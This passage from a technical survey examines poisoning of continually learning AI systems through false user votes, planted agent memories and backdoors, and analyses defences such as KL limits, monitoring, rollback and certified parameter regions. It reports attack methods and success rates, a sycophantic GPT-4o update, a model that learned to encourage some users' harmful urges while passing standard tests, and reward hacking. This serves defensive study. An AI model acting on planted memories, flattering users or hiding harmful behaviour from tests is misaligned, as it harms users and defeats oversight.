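The researchers built simulated feedback logs, usually of 2,000 examples. A tenth of the examples were poisoned, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. They then retrained Zephyr on these logs with KTO, which took less than an hour on one processor, and checked the results on Qwen.

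To set an upper bound, the researchers first wrote the plain question, the false answer and a favourable vote directly into the training data, which no outsider would have the access to do. The retrained model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Training on preferences can therefore change what a model says about facts, not just its tone.

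An attacker with only prompts and votes achieved less:

| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure option chosen in multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51%, or 65% with the plain question included (5% before) | Mostly unaffected |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | Mostly unaffected |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% insecure |

The multiple-choice questions offered two options, so a model that picked at random would choose the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore means the model stopped preferring the true statement about the animal but did not come to prefer the false one. The 65% result shows a modest preference for the false statement.

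The open answers matter more because people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. The open answers about the animal and the financial news changed little even with 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of open answers repeated the false claim.

The insecure code is more worrying. The attacker taught the model to write programs that skip checking a website's identity, which lets a third party intercept the data. A safety specification for a coding assistant could forbid this, and the retrained model did it in 60% of its open solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift the balance between two things a model already knows how to do than to make it assert something new.

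They also repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO and reported rates of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, far below the 51 to 65% under KTO. They describe the effect as comparable, but these figures don't support that, so the evidence that the attack works across training methods is thin. General scores again stayed almost the same, so checking them would not have revealed the attack.

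### Whether an attacker could supply enough votes

A lone user could not realistically supply 10% of the feedback on a product as large as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025. If one in a thousand of them cast a single vote (an invented rate), there would be 500,000 votes a week. An attacker would need 50,000 false votes to make up a tenth of that, far more than 200.

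However, the share of poisoned feedback may matter less than the number of poisoned examples. When Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback for the false financial news, success depended mainly on that number. With 100 poisoned examples diluted by 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in one direction, while feedback on other subjects pushes in unrelated directions and doesn't cancel them.

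That result makes the attack more plausible, but the experiment differed considerably from a commercial service. In the example above, 100 votes would be 0.02% of a week's total, about one-fiftieth of the smallest share tested in the experiment. The ordinary examples came from a general collection, so probably few of them concerned the stock market. On a popular subject, honest users would vote against the false answer. As with Cursor Tab, an attacker would be more likely to succeed on a subject that few people vote on.

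Providers can also discard suspicious votes or give them little weight beside other reward signals, but Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test such safeguards. Their results don't show whether later rounds of honest feedback would undo the damage, but they do establish that diluting false votes is not a dependable defence. This is why certificates for learning from feedback are useful.

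### Two deployed chatbots: Tay and GPT-4o

Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known early case of users corrupting a chatbot. Within a day it was posting racist messages. Microsoft suspended it and deleted as many as 96,000 of its tweets.

It is unclear from the public record whether conversations with those users changed Tay's policy or merely prompted bad replies, so Tay is poor evidence for poisoning. Tay's website, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, said that the bot got smarter the more people chatted with it. But some of the offensive messages were ones that users had asked Tay to repeat, while others were its own, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016). Repeating a message on request requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack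 that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe, and a spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

The link to training is clearer with GPT-4o, although there was no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a rollback to the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

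The update had added a reward signal based on users' votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that votes can favour agreeable replies. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the shift came from votes.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model, but a trial that measures approval is a weak check on a model that has learned to seek it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

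Williams and colleagues show that a model trained on user feedback can also learn to behave harmfully mainly with certain users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on votes from simulated users over repeated rounds of conversation and retraining. In one setting, the users discussed harmful urges, and a minority rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encouraged their urges, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change.

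The simulated users were deliberately made easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, but it shows how feedback from a small group can produce an unsafe policy that averages hide. Williams and colleagues note that some real users might vote strategically to encourage harmful behaviour, but they did not simulate such an attack.

### Learning while under attack

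Continued learning can also protect a model, as long as the attacker can't influence the reward. In *CLaaS* (short for "continual learning as a service"), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that retrains a language model during use. The system stores each conversation with its reward, reuses the stored conversations for several updates, and loads the updated weights into the running model.

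The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, rules to follow in each of 100 scenarios. A second model tried to make Qwen break the rules. This attacker had up to three attempts per scenario, was told after each one whether it had worked, and could reuse tricks that had worked before. A fixed program checked every reply against the rules and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Without any learning, Qwen resisted 54.3% of attacks when the attacker had one attempt and 27.2% when it had three.

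| How the defender learned | Attacks resisted at the end | Attacks resisted in scenarios not yet used for training |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – |
| Text records of earlier attacks | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| SDPO | 75.2% | 61.2% |

The last three methods update the weights. SDPO, which did best, uses a slowly changing copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher receives the checking program's comments and shows how the reply should have looked. Learning helped the defender a great deal, but only when it changed the weights. When the model had only a written record of past attacks, its success rate was no better than without learning. Fallah and colleagues attribute this to the defender having to keep every rule, while an attacker needs only one weakness.

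The final scores include scenarios from the training stream, so the right-hand column is a better guide to how the model handles new attacks. The program checked only whether a reply followed the rules, so it did not measure whether the model became less helpful.

The attacker in this experiment could choose what the model experienced but not how the program scored it. If the attacker had cast the votes, it could have rewarded each broken rule, and the same updates would have trained the model to break more of them. Reusing stored conversations would have increased the effect of these false rewards. Fallah and colleagues hope to replace the fixed program with signals from the environment, including text and the judgements of other language models, and attackers may be able to manipulate some of those signals.

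### False entries in an agent's memory

Many chatbots and agents now store notes about their users and past tasks. When a new conversation starts, the system looks up notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. A false note can therefore affect later conversations, which makes it a form of poisoning even though the model's weights stay the same.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that records the statement as a preference might also leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

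Such an attack has to pass through three stages. The agent must store the false entry, find it again in a later conversation, and then act on it. An outsider can achieve the first stage without direct access to the memory, because agents fill it from what they read. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which this happens:

- The agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something.
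- It applies a general rule to save useful information.
- It summarises a long conversation to make room.
- It turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Most systems treat stored text as trustworthy and keep no reliable record of where it came from. In tests on two agents, attacks got their content into memory about half the time on average.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the stages separately on six recent models. The attacker planted text in a document that the user asked the assistant to process. GPT-5.5 stored the intended false preference in 99.8% of cases when it managed its own memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2% of cases, but in only 6.5% when the false entry was meant to change how an agent acts. Once a relevant entry was in the model's context, agents acted on it in 60 to 89% of cases.

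That last range leaves out the attacks that fail at an earlier stage. Across all three stages, the success rate for agents on related tasks ran from 3% to 66%, depending on the model. On unrelated tasks it was at most 5%. The researchers also took some attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false entry in 24 of 25 attempts, which confirms that the weakness exists outside the laboratory. That rate doesn't estimate how often an arbitrary attack would work, because the researchers had selected successful ones.

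Yang and colleagues followed the effects for longer. Their agents, built on GPT-5.6 Luna, worked through series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks using one of five memory systems. The attacker added one piece of text to something the agent read during the first task, then did nothing more. In some runs, another language model had first refined that text by trial and error against the same kind of memory. The table shows the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

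| Memory system | Similar tasks, basic text | Similar tasks, refined text | Mixed tasks after a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Four of the five systems stored the basic text in nearly every run, so most of the variation came from later stages. Graphiti often kept the false text but returned only short facts, which could omit it. In the last column, the agents had about 50 harmless conversations in memory before the attack, and these competed with the false entry for retrieval.

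The low percentages in that column understate the danger from an attacker who needs to succeed only once. With Memora, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks, but at least one task went wrong in 45% of the runs.

Accurate entries can offer some protection. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), starting with correct and relevant memories cut the rate at which false entries got into GPT-4o-mini's memory to 25%, and attacks on a Llama model stopped working. Ten undefended agents without such memories did much worse in *MemPoison* (2026), where poisoned memory moved between 55 and 67% of responses to the attacker's target. With clean memory, all ten scored above 91% on the same kind of task. These rates can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' figures, which count every later task, including those the false entry had no bearing on.

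Warnings in the model's standing instructions protect some models better than others. One carefully refined set of warnings reduced the rate of storing false preferences to 6.2% in Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, but the rate rose to 64.6% when Pulipaka and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the warnings. With the same warnings, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at zero.

Poisoned memory normally affects one user, whereas poisoned votes can affect everyone who uses the retrained model. Poisoned memory is also easier to repair in principle, since an operator can read the entries and delete the false ones. But by then the false content may have spread to other entries, which would remain after the original was deleted. In all five systems that Yang and colleagues tested, agents sometimes wrote false content into new entries, for instance when recording a task in which they had followed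 it. Dash and colleagues see a greater risk in agents that turn finished tasks into procedures and keep refining them. Such an agent may treat each error-free run as proof that every step is sound, including any that an attacker inserted.

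## Limits on how fast and how far a policy may change

Most of the attacks described so far accumulate many small changes to a policy. An operator can therefore resist them by limiting the changes, without knowing who the attacker is or which channel the attacker controls. A speed limit restricts how much the policy may change in one update or one day, while a distance limit restricts how far it may ever move from a tested version. Most learning systems already have speed limits to keep training stable, but a patient attacker can get past them.

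### The available limits

| Limit | Rule | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate cap | Multiply each correction by a small α | Speed of change in estimates or weights |
| Gradient clipping | Shorten any correction larger than c to size c | Speed of change in weights, at most αc per update |
| Divergence from the previous policy | Keep each new policy close to the last one | Speed of change in behaviour |
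| Divergence from a fixed reference policy | Keep every policy close to one tested version | Total change in behaviour |
| Update frequency | Make at most N updates a day | Speed of change over time |
| Freezing with rollback | After an alarm, stop learning and restore a saved version | Total change, once someone or something raises the alarm |

A learning-rate cap and gradient clipping limit changes to the numbers an agent learns, but they don't directly limit changes to its behaviour. If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and its top two actions have values of 1.00 and 0.99, it will switch to the second action once that action's value rises by 0.02. A much larger increase for an action with a far lower value may not change the agent's behaviour at all.

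Limits on behaviour usually rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a new policy π′ differs from an old policy π in a state s:

KL(π′ ‖ π) = Σ π′(a | s) log [ π′(a | s) / π(a | s) ]

The sum runs over the actions a, and the divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. With two actions, raising the probability of one from 50% to 51% gives a divergence of 0.0002, and raising it to 60% gives 0.02.

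Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older relative of PPO, caps the KL divergence between successive policies. PPO has a similar effect by a simpler method. It stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has risen or fallen by a set fraction, often a fifth, since the last round. For language models, engineers typically subtract a penalty from the reward instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the average of

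reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the reference policy π_ref is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### Why speed limits fail against a patient attacker

In the Oakland example, ten inflated fares raised the estimate from $225 to $303 at a learning rate of 0.1. At a rate of 0.01, the accomplices would need about 105 inflated fares to do the same. The lower rate would slow the attack but not prevent it, and honest trips would also take about ten times as long to correct the estimate.

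A cap on the KL divergence between successive policies has the same weakness. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any action can change by at most √(KL/2) per update. If the cap is 0.0002, that limit is 0.01. After 100 updates, which would take about eight days with Cursor Tab's two-hour rounds, the limits add up to 1, so they no longer rule out a change from never taking an action to always taking it.

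This calculation slightly overstates the attacker's speed, because a KL cap allows smaller steps when an action is very rare or almost certain. If every update takes the largest permitted step, raising the probability of one of two actions from 1% to 99% takes about 137 updates, or 11 days. PPO's rule can be much looser. If an action's probability may rise by a fifth of its current value each round, it can go from 1% to over 50% in 22 rounds, or less than two days.

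Random disturbances are far less dangerous under the same limit because they push the policy in different directions and partly cancel out. A hundred steps of 0.01 in random directions typically end about 0.1 from the start, whereas an attacker can point them all the same way and move the policy a distance of 1. An operator who has seen a policy barely move under ordinary noise therefore can't conclude that the speed limit will keep it from moving far under attack.

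### What a distance limit allows

A limit on a policy's distance from a fixed reference policy bounds its total change, however many updates it goes through. For example, if the KL divergence between the two must stay within 0.02, no action's probability can differ from its value under the reference by more than 0.1.

The limit is tighter in absolute terms for rare actions. An action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time can rise only to about 3.6%. But an action with a probability of one in a million can rise to about one in 350, nearly 3,000 times as often. Whether that is acceptable depends on the action and on how often the agent faces the choice. For example, if a forbidden action has a probability of 0.1, an agent that faces the choice 50 times has a 99.5% chance of taking it at least once.

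A more serious gap appears when the limit applies to the average over states, as it does in TRPO and in the textbook formula for language models. Suppose a critical state makes up 0.1% of an agent's experience, and the reference policy takes the forbidden action there 1% of the time. If the new policy always takes that action there, the divergence is 4.6 in that state but adds only 0.0046 to the average, less than a quarter of an allowance of 0.02. The policy can therefore stay well within its limit and still be unsafe in the critical state. An operator can close this gap by applying the limit to each state separately, but in a large system no one can check every state, and the agent may rarely visit the critical ones.

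A penalty on divergence is also weaker than a cap, because a large enough false reward can outweigh it. For an agent that makes one decision at a time, the best policy under the penalty is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

where r(a) is the reward for action a. Suppose β is 0.1 and the attacker makes an unsafe action's reward appear 0.5 higher than that of its equally good alternative. The odds of the unsafe action rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so an action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time now has a probability of 60%. With β at 1, the same false reward raises it only to 1.6%. The penalty therefore gives a definite limit only if the operator also limits how much the learned reward can change. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker who adds enough false preferences to a set of honest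 ones can steer a learner to a chosen policy despite such a penalty.

The reference must also stay fixed. Some training methods periodically replace it with the current policy so that the model can keep improving. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds of training with such resets have the same best policy as one round with a penalty k times weaker. Ten rounds at a β of 1 are equivalent to one round at a β of 0.1, which raises the figure in the example above from 1.6% to 60%. An operator who uses each new release as the next reference therefore limits how far the policy moves per release, but not how far it moves in total.

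### How speed limits help monitoring

A limit on how fast a policy may change is useful if someone checks the policy before it can move far. The drift before detection is at most the shift allowed per update multiplied by the number of updates between reviews. If each update may shift the policy by 0.01 and there are twelve updates a day, an operator who can tolerate a drift of 0.05 has to review the policy every five updates, or every ten hours.

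With weekly reviews, the policy would update 84 times between reviews, so each update could shift a probability by only 0.0006. Because the shift depends on the square root of the KL divergence, the KL cap would have to be about 280 times smaller, roughly 0.0000007. That would slow useful learning just as severely.

Updates made while people decide how to respond also add to the total change. OpenAI took about five days from starting to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update to finishing the rollback. In that time, a system updating twelve times a day would have made about 60 more updates, enough for a shift of 0.6 under the same limit. An operator can avoid this by freezing the policy as soon as a check fails and investigating afterwards.

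Reviews have to compare the current policy with a fixed, tested version. If each review compares it only with the version from the previous review, an attacker can keep every difference too small to notice. The most recent saved version may already contain part of the attack, so the operator needs to roll back to a copy from before the manipulation began. The operator also has to remove the false data, or the restored agent may learn the same behavior again.

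### Gradual poisoning of anomaly detectors

The clearest experiments on patient attackers involve anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and flag anything different. Many detectors keep learning after deployment, as adaptive agents do, though they don't choose actions in an environment.

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked an anomaly detector for Abilene, a backbone network that linked 12 sites. The detector finds the main patterns of variation in traffic and raises an alarm when a measurement doesn't fit them. It relearns these patterns each week from the previous week's traffic, after discarding anything it flagged as abnormal.

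An attacker who plans to overwhelm a victim by flooding one route with traffic first sends junk traffic along that route, so that large swings there come to look normal. In what Rubinstein and colleagues call a "Boiling Frog" attack, the attacker sends a little more junk each week. Each new model learns from data that the last model accepted, so what counts as normal shifts as the junk traffic grows.

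Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker increased average traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, it missed 50% after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. To make it miss 50% after a single week, the attacker would have needed an increase of about 18%. Filtering did little to stop the slower attacks, rejecting only about 5% of their junk traffic. It rejected much more of the 15% attack at first, but after a month that rate had also fallen to about 5%.

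The multi-week experiments used artificial traffic modelled on one real week, because real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work reliably even without an attack. The artificial traffic had no long-term changes, which should have made the detector's task easier. Other detectors may resist gradual poisoning better. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that neural-network detectors trained online in industrial control systems were harder to poison this way.

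### When an attacker's progress stays bounded

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates how far an attacker can move a simpler detector. The detector represents each piece of data as a point and keeps the average of past points as its centre. It accepts a new point within a fixed radius of the centre, then updates the centre. The attacker's best strategy is to place each false point at the edge of the accepted region, towards the attack that the attacker wants the detector to eventually let through.

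Displacement is how far the centre has moved towards that attack, in radii. The detector starts with n honest points, and i is the number of points that have arrived since.

| Situation | Displacement | With n = 1,000 and i = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every new point is false, and the detector keeps all past points | At most ln(1 + i/n) | 1.8 |
| Every new point is false, and the detector's memory stays at n points | i/n | 5 |
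| The memory stays at n points, and a share ν of new points is false | On average at most ν/(1 − ν) | 0.05, if ν is 5% |

A detector that keeps every point adapts more slowly over time, because each new point has less influence on the average. An attacker would need about 147,000 false points to move it by five radii. This resembles a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, and it has the same drawback of making the system slow to follow genuine change. A detector with a fixed memory stays responsive, but an attacker can move it the same distance with 5,000 false points.

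If only a share ν of the points is false, the attack moves the centre outwards by an average of ν/n per new point, and the honest points pull it back by an average of (1 − ν)D/n, where D is the displacement so far. The two balance when D equals ν/(1 − ν), and the centre then stops advancing, however long the attacker continues.

This bound holds only if the honest data stay centred on the starting point, the radius doesn't change, and the attacker's share stays fixed. The detector must also keep accepting honest points, because those it rejects no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore cap false alarms. If the detector rejects too many honest points, the operator turns off learning or restores a safe version.

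A test of the bounds used web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 real attack programs. The calculated share of traffic that an attacker needed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the program. In simulation, the attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2% succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%, and the one with a predicted threshold of 5.5% succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%. A false-alarm cap of 0.5% worked in this setting. A cap that was too low would have kept learning switched off almost permanently, and an attacker who wanted to stop a system from adapting could try to trigger the cap.

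The bound is encouraging for adapting agents only if honest experience keeps correcting whichever belief the attacker is changing. That correction ends if the agent stops taking a safe action. Honest data on other subjects don't replace it, which may be why ordinary feedback did so little to dilute the false votes in Hillel and colleagues' experiment.

### Remedies from adaptive control

Control engineers have developed three remedies for the kind of drift that Rohrs and colleagues demonstrated in a controller's weights.

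A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is below a threshold. In the earlier illustration, an error wave of amplitude 0.2 shifted a weight by 0.1 per second. With no other errors present, a dead zone of 0.25 would stop that drift. However, the controller would also ignore every genuine error below 0.25, and an attacker could exceed the threshold with a slightly larger signal.

Leakage adds a pull towards a trusted value k₀ to the controller's usual correction, −g e w:

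dk/dt = −g e w − σ(k − k₀)

Here σ sets the strength of the pull. If the attack keeps pushing the weight by 0.1 per second and σ is 0.05, the weight settles 2 units from k₀, where the push and the pull are equal. A stronger push moves it further, so leakage, like a KL penalty, limits the change only if the push is bounded. Leakage also pulls the weight away from better settings when nobody is attacking.

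Parameter projection keeps each weight within a permitted range by discarding the part of any update that would take it outside. This limits how far the parameters can move in total. It protects the system only if every combination of weights within the ranges is safe, which requires a separate proof.

### Guarding an adaptive controller

These remedies make the learner's policy harder to change. Another approach is to let the learner adapt but prevent it from doing harm. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* sets out two arguments for how an aircraft with an adaptive controller might be certified.

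One approach uses the Simplex architecture, which Rushby attributes to Lui Sha. An untrusted adaptive controller flies an aircraft inside a protected range, and a conventional, certified controller takes over if the aircraft reaches the edge. A monitor detects the edge by tracking a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as a stable system returns to its intended state, as a pendulum's energy does while it settles. The conventional controller can be crude because it only has to be safe, and the design doesn't require predicting what the adaptive controller will learn.

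The guard must take over early enough for the conventional controller to recover, and it can respond only to dangers that the monitor measures. It also needs inputs that the attacker can't alter, since a false position reading could mislead both the guard and the learner. Rushby considers the arrangement attractive for improving efficiency in normal flight but not for damaged aircraft, where the conventional controller may no longer work. He thinks an automatic switch to adaptive control after damage would be impossible to certify.

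The other argument combines two assumptions: the conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable if the adaptation is small, and the adaptation stays small if the conventional part works well. An attacker can undermine this argument with false inputs that cause large adaptation even when the conventional part is working properly. Rushby also suggests using a monitor to force the adaptation to stay small. The stability proof then no longer depends on the environment being free of manipulation, but it still has to establish how small the adaptation must be. No limit, including a KL limit of 0.02, can be assumed safe just because it sounds small. Rushby notes that aviation software guidelines are a further obstacle because they expect a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm.

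### The price of the limits

Any limit that blocks an attacker's changes also blocks genuine changes of the same size. With a maximum shift of 0.01 per update, a policy that should change an action's probability by 0.3 needs at least 30 updates, or two and a half days at twelve updates a day. A distance limit of 0.02 would prevent the change altogether. On New Year's Eve, Lyft's system had to revise its estimates for Miami within hours, and a tight limit would have kept it using the previous week's estimates.

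Experiments on language models show the same trade-off. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a strong penalty limits performance to what the reference policy makes possible, while a weak one allows reward hacking, in which the model exploits errors in the reward to score highly in ways the designers did not intend. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports finding good policies with a large KL divergence from the reference, which a strict limit would have excluded.

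A limit also preserves the reference policy's faults. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training made reward hacking less common, but raising the KL penalty to 0.3 removed this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Adding a KL penalty doesn't always help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small language models on scores from other models acting as judges. With some judges, the training score kept rising while a stronger judge's ratings of the replies fell. Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance. A flawed reward caused the problem, not an attacker, so this is only indirect evidence about such limits under attack.

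Few studies have tested these limits against deliberate attacks. The most direct test is by Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026). In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, they attacked the training of a small wheeled robot that navigates by camera and laser scanner. They altered 5% of the training steps to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent perceives a particular trigger, in this case a printed patch on the floor. They then ran the trained policies on a real robot and measured how often it carried out the attacker's chosen action, such as driving towards an obstacle, after seeing the patch.

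| Attack | Success against PPO | Success against TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' method | 83.5% | 76.3% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 11.9% |

TRPO's explicit KL cap did not prevent the backdoor, and the strongest attack worked more than 75% of the time. Robots trained with that attack still completed 89.1% of normal trips under PPO and 90.7% under TRPO, compared with 91.1% and 93.4% for unpoisoned robots, so a test without the patch would have revealed little.

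The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limits, because PPO and TRPO differ in other ways and Huang and colleagues did not test either algorithm with its limit removed or tightened. Their attacker also trained the policy directly towards the chosen action on the altered steps, which an outsider who controls only the robot's surroundings could not do. Both algorithms restrict how much the policy changes in each update but not how far it moves from the original policy in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether a limit on total distance would have stopped the attack.

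## Confining updates to parameters proved safe

Parameter projection protects a system only if every set of parameters it permits is safe, and two recent papers show how to prove this. Before deployment, the operator computes a safe parameter region, in which every policy provably meets the specification. If an update moves the parameters outside this region, a projection step returns them to the nearest point inside it. The proof covers every point in the region, so it holds whatever data produced the update.

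The operator also doesn't have to test the agent again after each update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) points out that US guidelines for medical devices allow planned updates to a model only if the maker can show in advance that the updates are safe.

### Checking a whole box of policies

In both papers the region is usually a box, where each weight has its own lower and upper limit. Even a small box contains infinitely many policies, so nobody can test them one at a time. Interval bound propagation checks them together by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For a given input, it finds a lower and an upper bound on the score that any weights in the box could give each action. If a safe action's lower bound is above the upper bound of every unsafe action, every policy in the box chooses a safe action for that input.

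Suppose the delivery drone from the earlier example has two inputs and two actions. The input p is 1 if a person is within five metres ahead and 0 otherwise. The input l is 1 if the delivery is late and 0 otherwise. The drone takes the action with the higher score:

stop = 2p + 0l

forward = 0p + 1l

The specification forbids flying forward when p is 1. If the drone is also late, stopping scores 2 and flying forward scores 1, so it stops.

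Now let each of the four weights move by up to 0.2. The ranges of the two scores are the sums of the ranges of their weights:

stop: [1.8, 2.2] + [−0.2, 0.2] = [1.6, 2.4]

forward: [−0.2, 0.2] + [0.8, 1.2] = [0.6, 1.4]

The lowest score for stop, 1.6, is above the highest for forward, 1.4, so every policy in the box stops. If there is a person ahead and the delivery is on time, the weights on l don't matter, so stop scores at least 1.8 and forward at most 0.2. No other state has a forbidden action, so the proof is complete.

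Suppose an update would raise forward's weight on lateness from 1 to 2.5. The projection step cuts it back to 1.2, and the drone still stops for people. A box that let each weight move by 0.3 would not be safe, because the ranges would be [1.4, 2.6] and [0.4, 1.6], and some policies in the box would fly at the person. If every weight can move by the same amount, the limit is 0.25.

In a network with several layers, the score ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next. The calculation is still sound, but it can fail to prove things that are true because it ignores how the values in different ranges depend on each other. Suppose both actions depend on a hidden value h between 0.8 and 1.2, with stop scoring 2h and forward 1.5h. Stop always scores higher, but the method can't prove it because it compares the separate ranges, [1.6, 2.4] and [1.2, 1.8], which overlap.

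### Finding a box with room to learn

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a safe region around the current parameters a locally invariant domain. More exactly, it is a connected set T of parameters, including the current ones, in which every θ′ satisfies

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ

Here φ scores the model's output on an input x with correct answer y. Lower scores are better, and δ is the highest acceptable average score. In the experiments, φ is based on the model's error rate on a task it has already learned.

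A region that contains only the current parameters meets this definition but allows no learning, so the researchers look for the largest one. An exact search over all possible shapes is intractable. They restrict the search to boxes and adjust the limits to maximise

size of the box + λ (δ − worst-case average of φ)

Interval bound propagation gives an upper bound on the worst-case average. The algorithm alternates between changing the box's limits to increase the objective and adjusting λ, the penalty for breaking the safety condition. If the bound exceeds δ, λ rises until the box shrinks. The search uses a smooth substitute for accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps. A separate check then certifies the finished box using accuracy itself.

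A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the drone example, the amounts by which the four weights may move must add up to less than 1, so the box's volume is largest when each amount is just under 0.25. If the drone needs to change forward's weight on lateness by 0.6, a smaller box that allows 0.6 for that weight and 0.1 for each of the others would be better.

The researchers found the same problem in practice. Their algorithm tended to give wide ranges to weights that hardly affected the output and to keep the weights that mattered most almost fixed. The boxes that worked best for learning a new task appeared early, so the researchers save several during the search and project the updated weights onto whichever box suits the new data.

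A small sample of data from the next task helps even more, because it shows which weights need room to change. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the new task rose from 20% with an unguided box to 73% with the sample, although results varied widely between runs. The best result without the sample was 39%. False data in the sample could make the box less useful but not unsafe, since the final check doesn't rely on the sample.

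A model that learns several tasks in turn has to stay within the overlap of all their boxes. That overlap can shrink with each task, and may eventually leave no room to learn.

### Results on classifiers

The main experiments split standard image datasets into five tasks of two classes each and trained a model on the tasks in turn. On handwritten digits, the method was competitive with established ways to prevent forgetting in the hardest setting, where the model must distinguish all the digits it has seen so far. It also guaranteed a minimum accuracy, which those methods do not. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

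They also tested text classifiers built on large language models from companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba. A classifier learned to recognise hate speech from one dataset and then from five others. Confining the updates sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data, but the guarantees for the original dataset were often substantial. However, the researchers changed only a final layer on top of each frozen language model, and did much the same with the larger image model. The results therefore don't show that anyone can compute a useful box for all the weights of a large network.

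Frozen early layers may be hard to avoid. Small ranges in early layers grow as they pass through later ones, so the algorithm tends to leave early weights little or no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

The guarantee also covers only average accuracy on inputs like those the operator sampled. With 1,000 held-out examples and 99% confidence, the operator must allow 4.8 percentage points for sampling error. Even a guaranteed accuracy of 95% would be a poor safety specification for a drone, because the 5% of errors could include every case with a person ahead.

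### From average accuracy to forbidden actions

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, adapt the method to reinforcement learning and require safety in every state that has a forbidden action. Their method, SafeAdapt, begins with a labelling function:

U(s, a) = 1 if action a in state s has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and 0 otherwise

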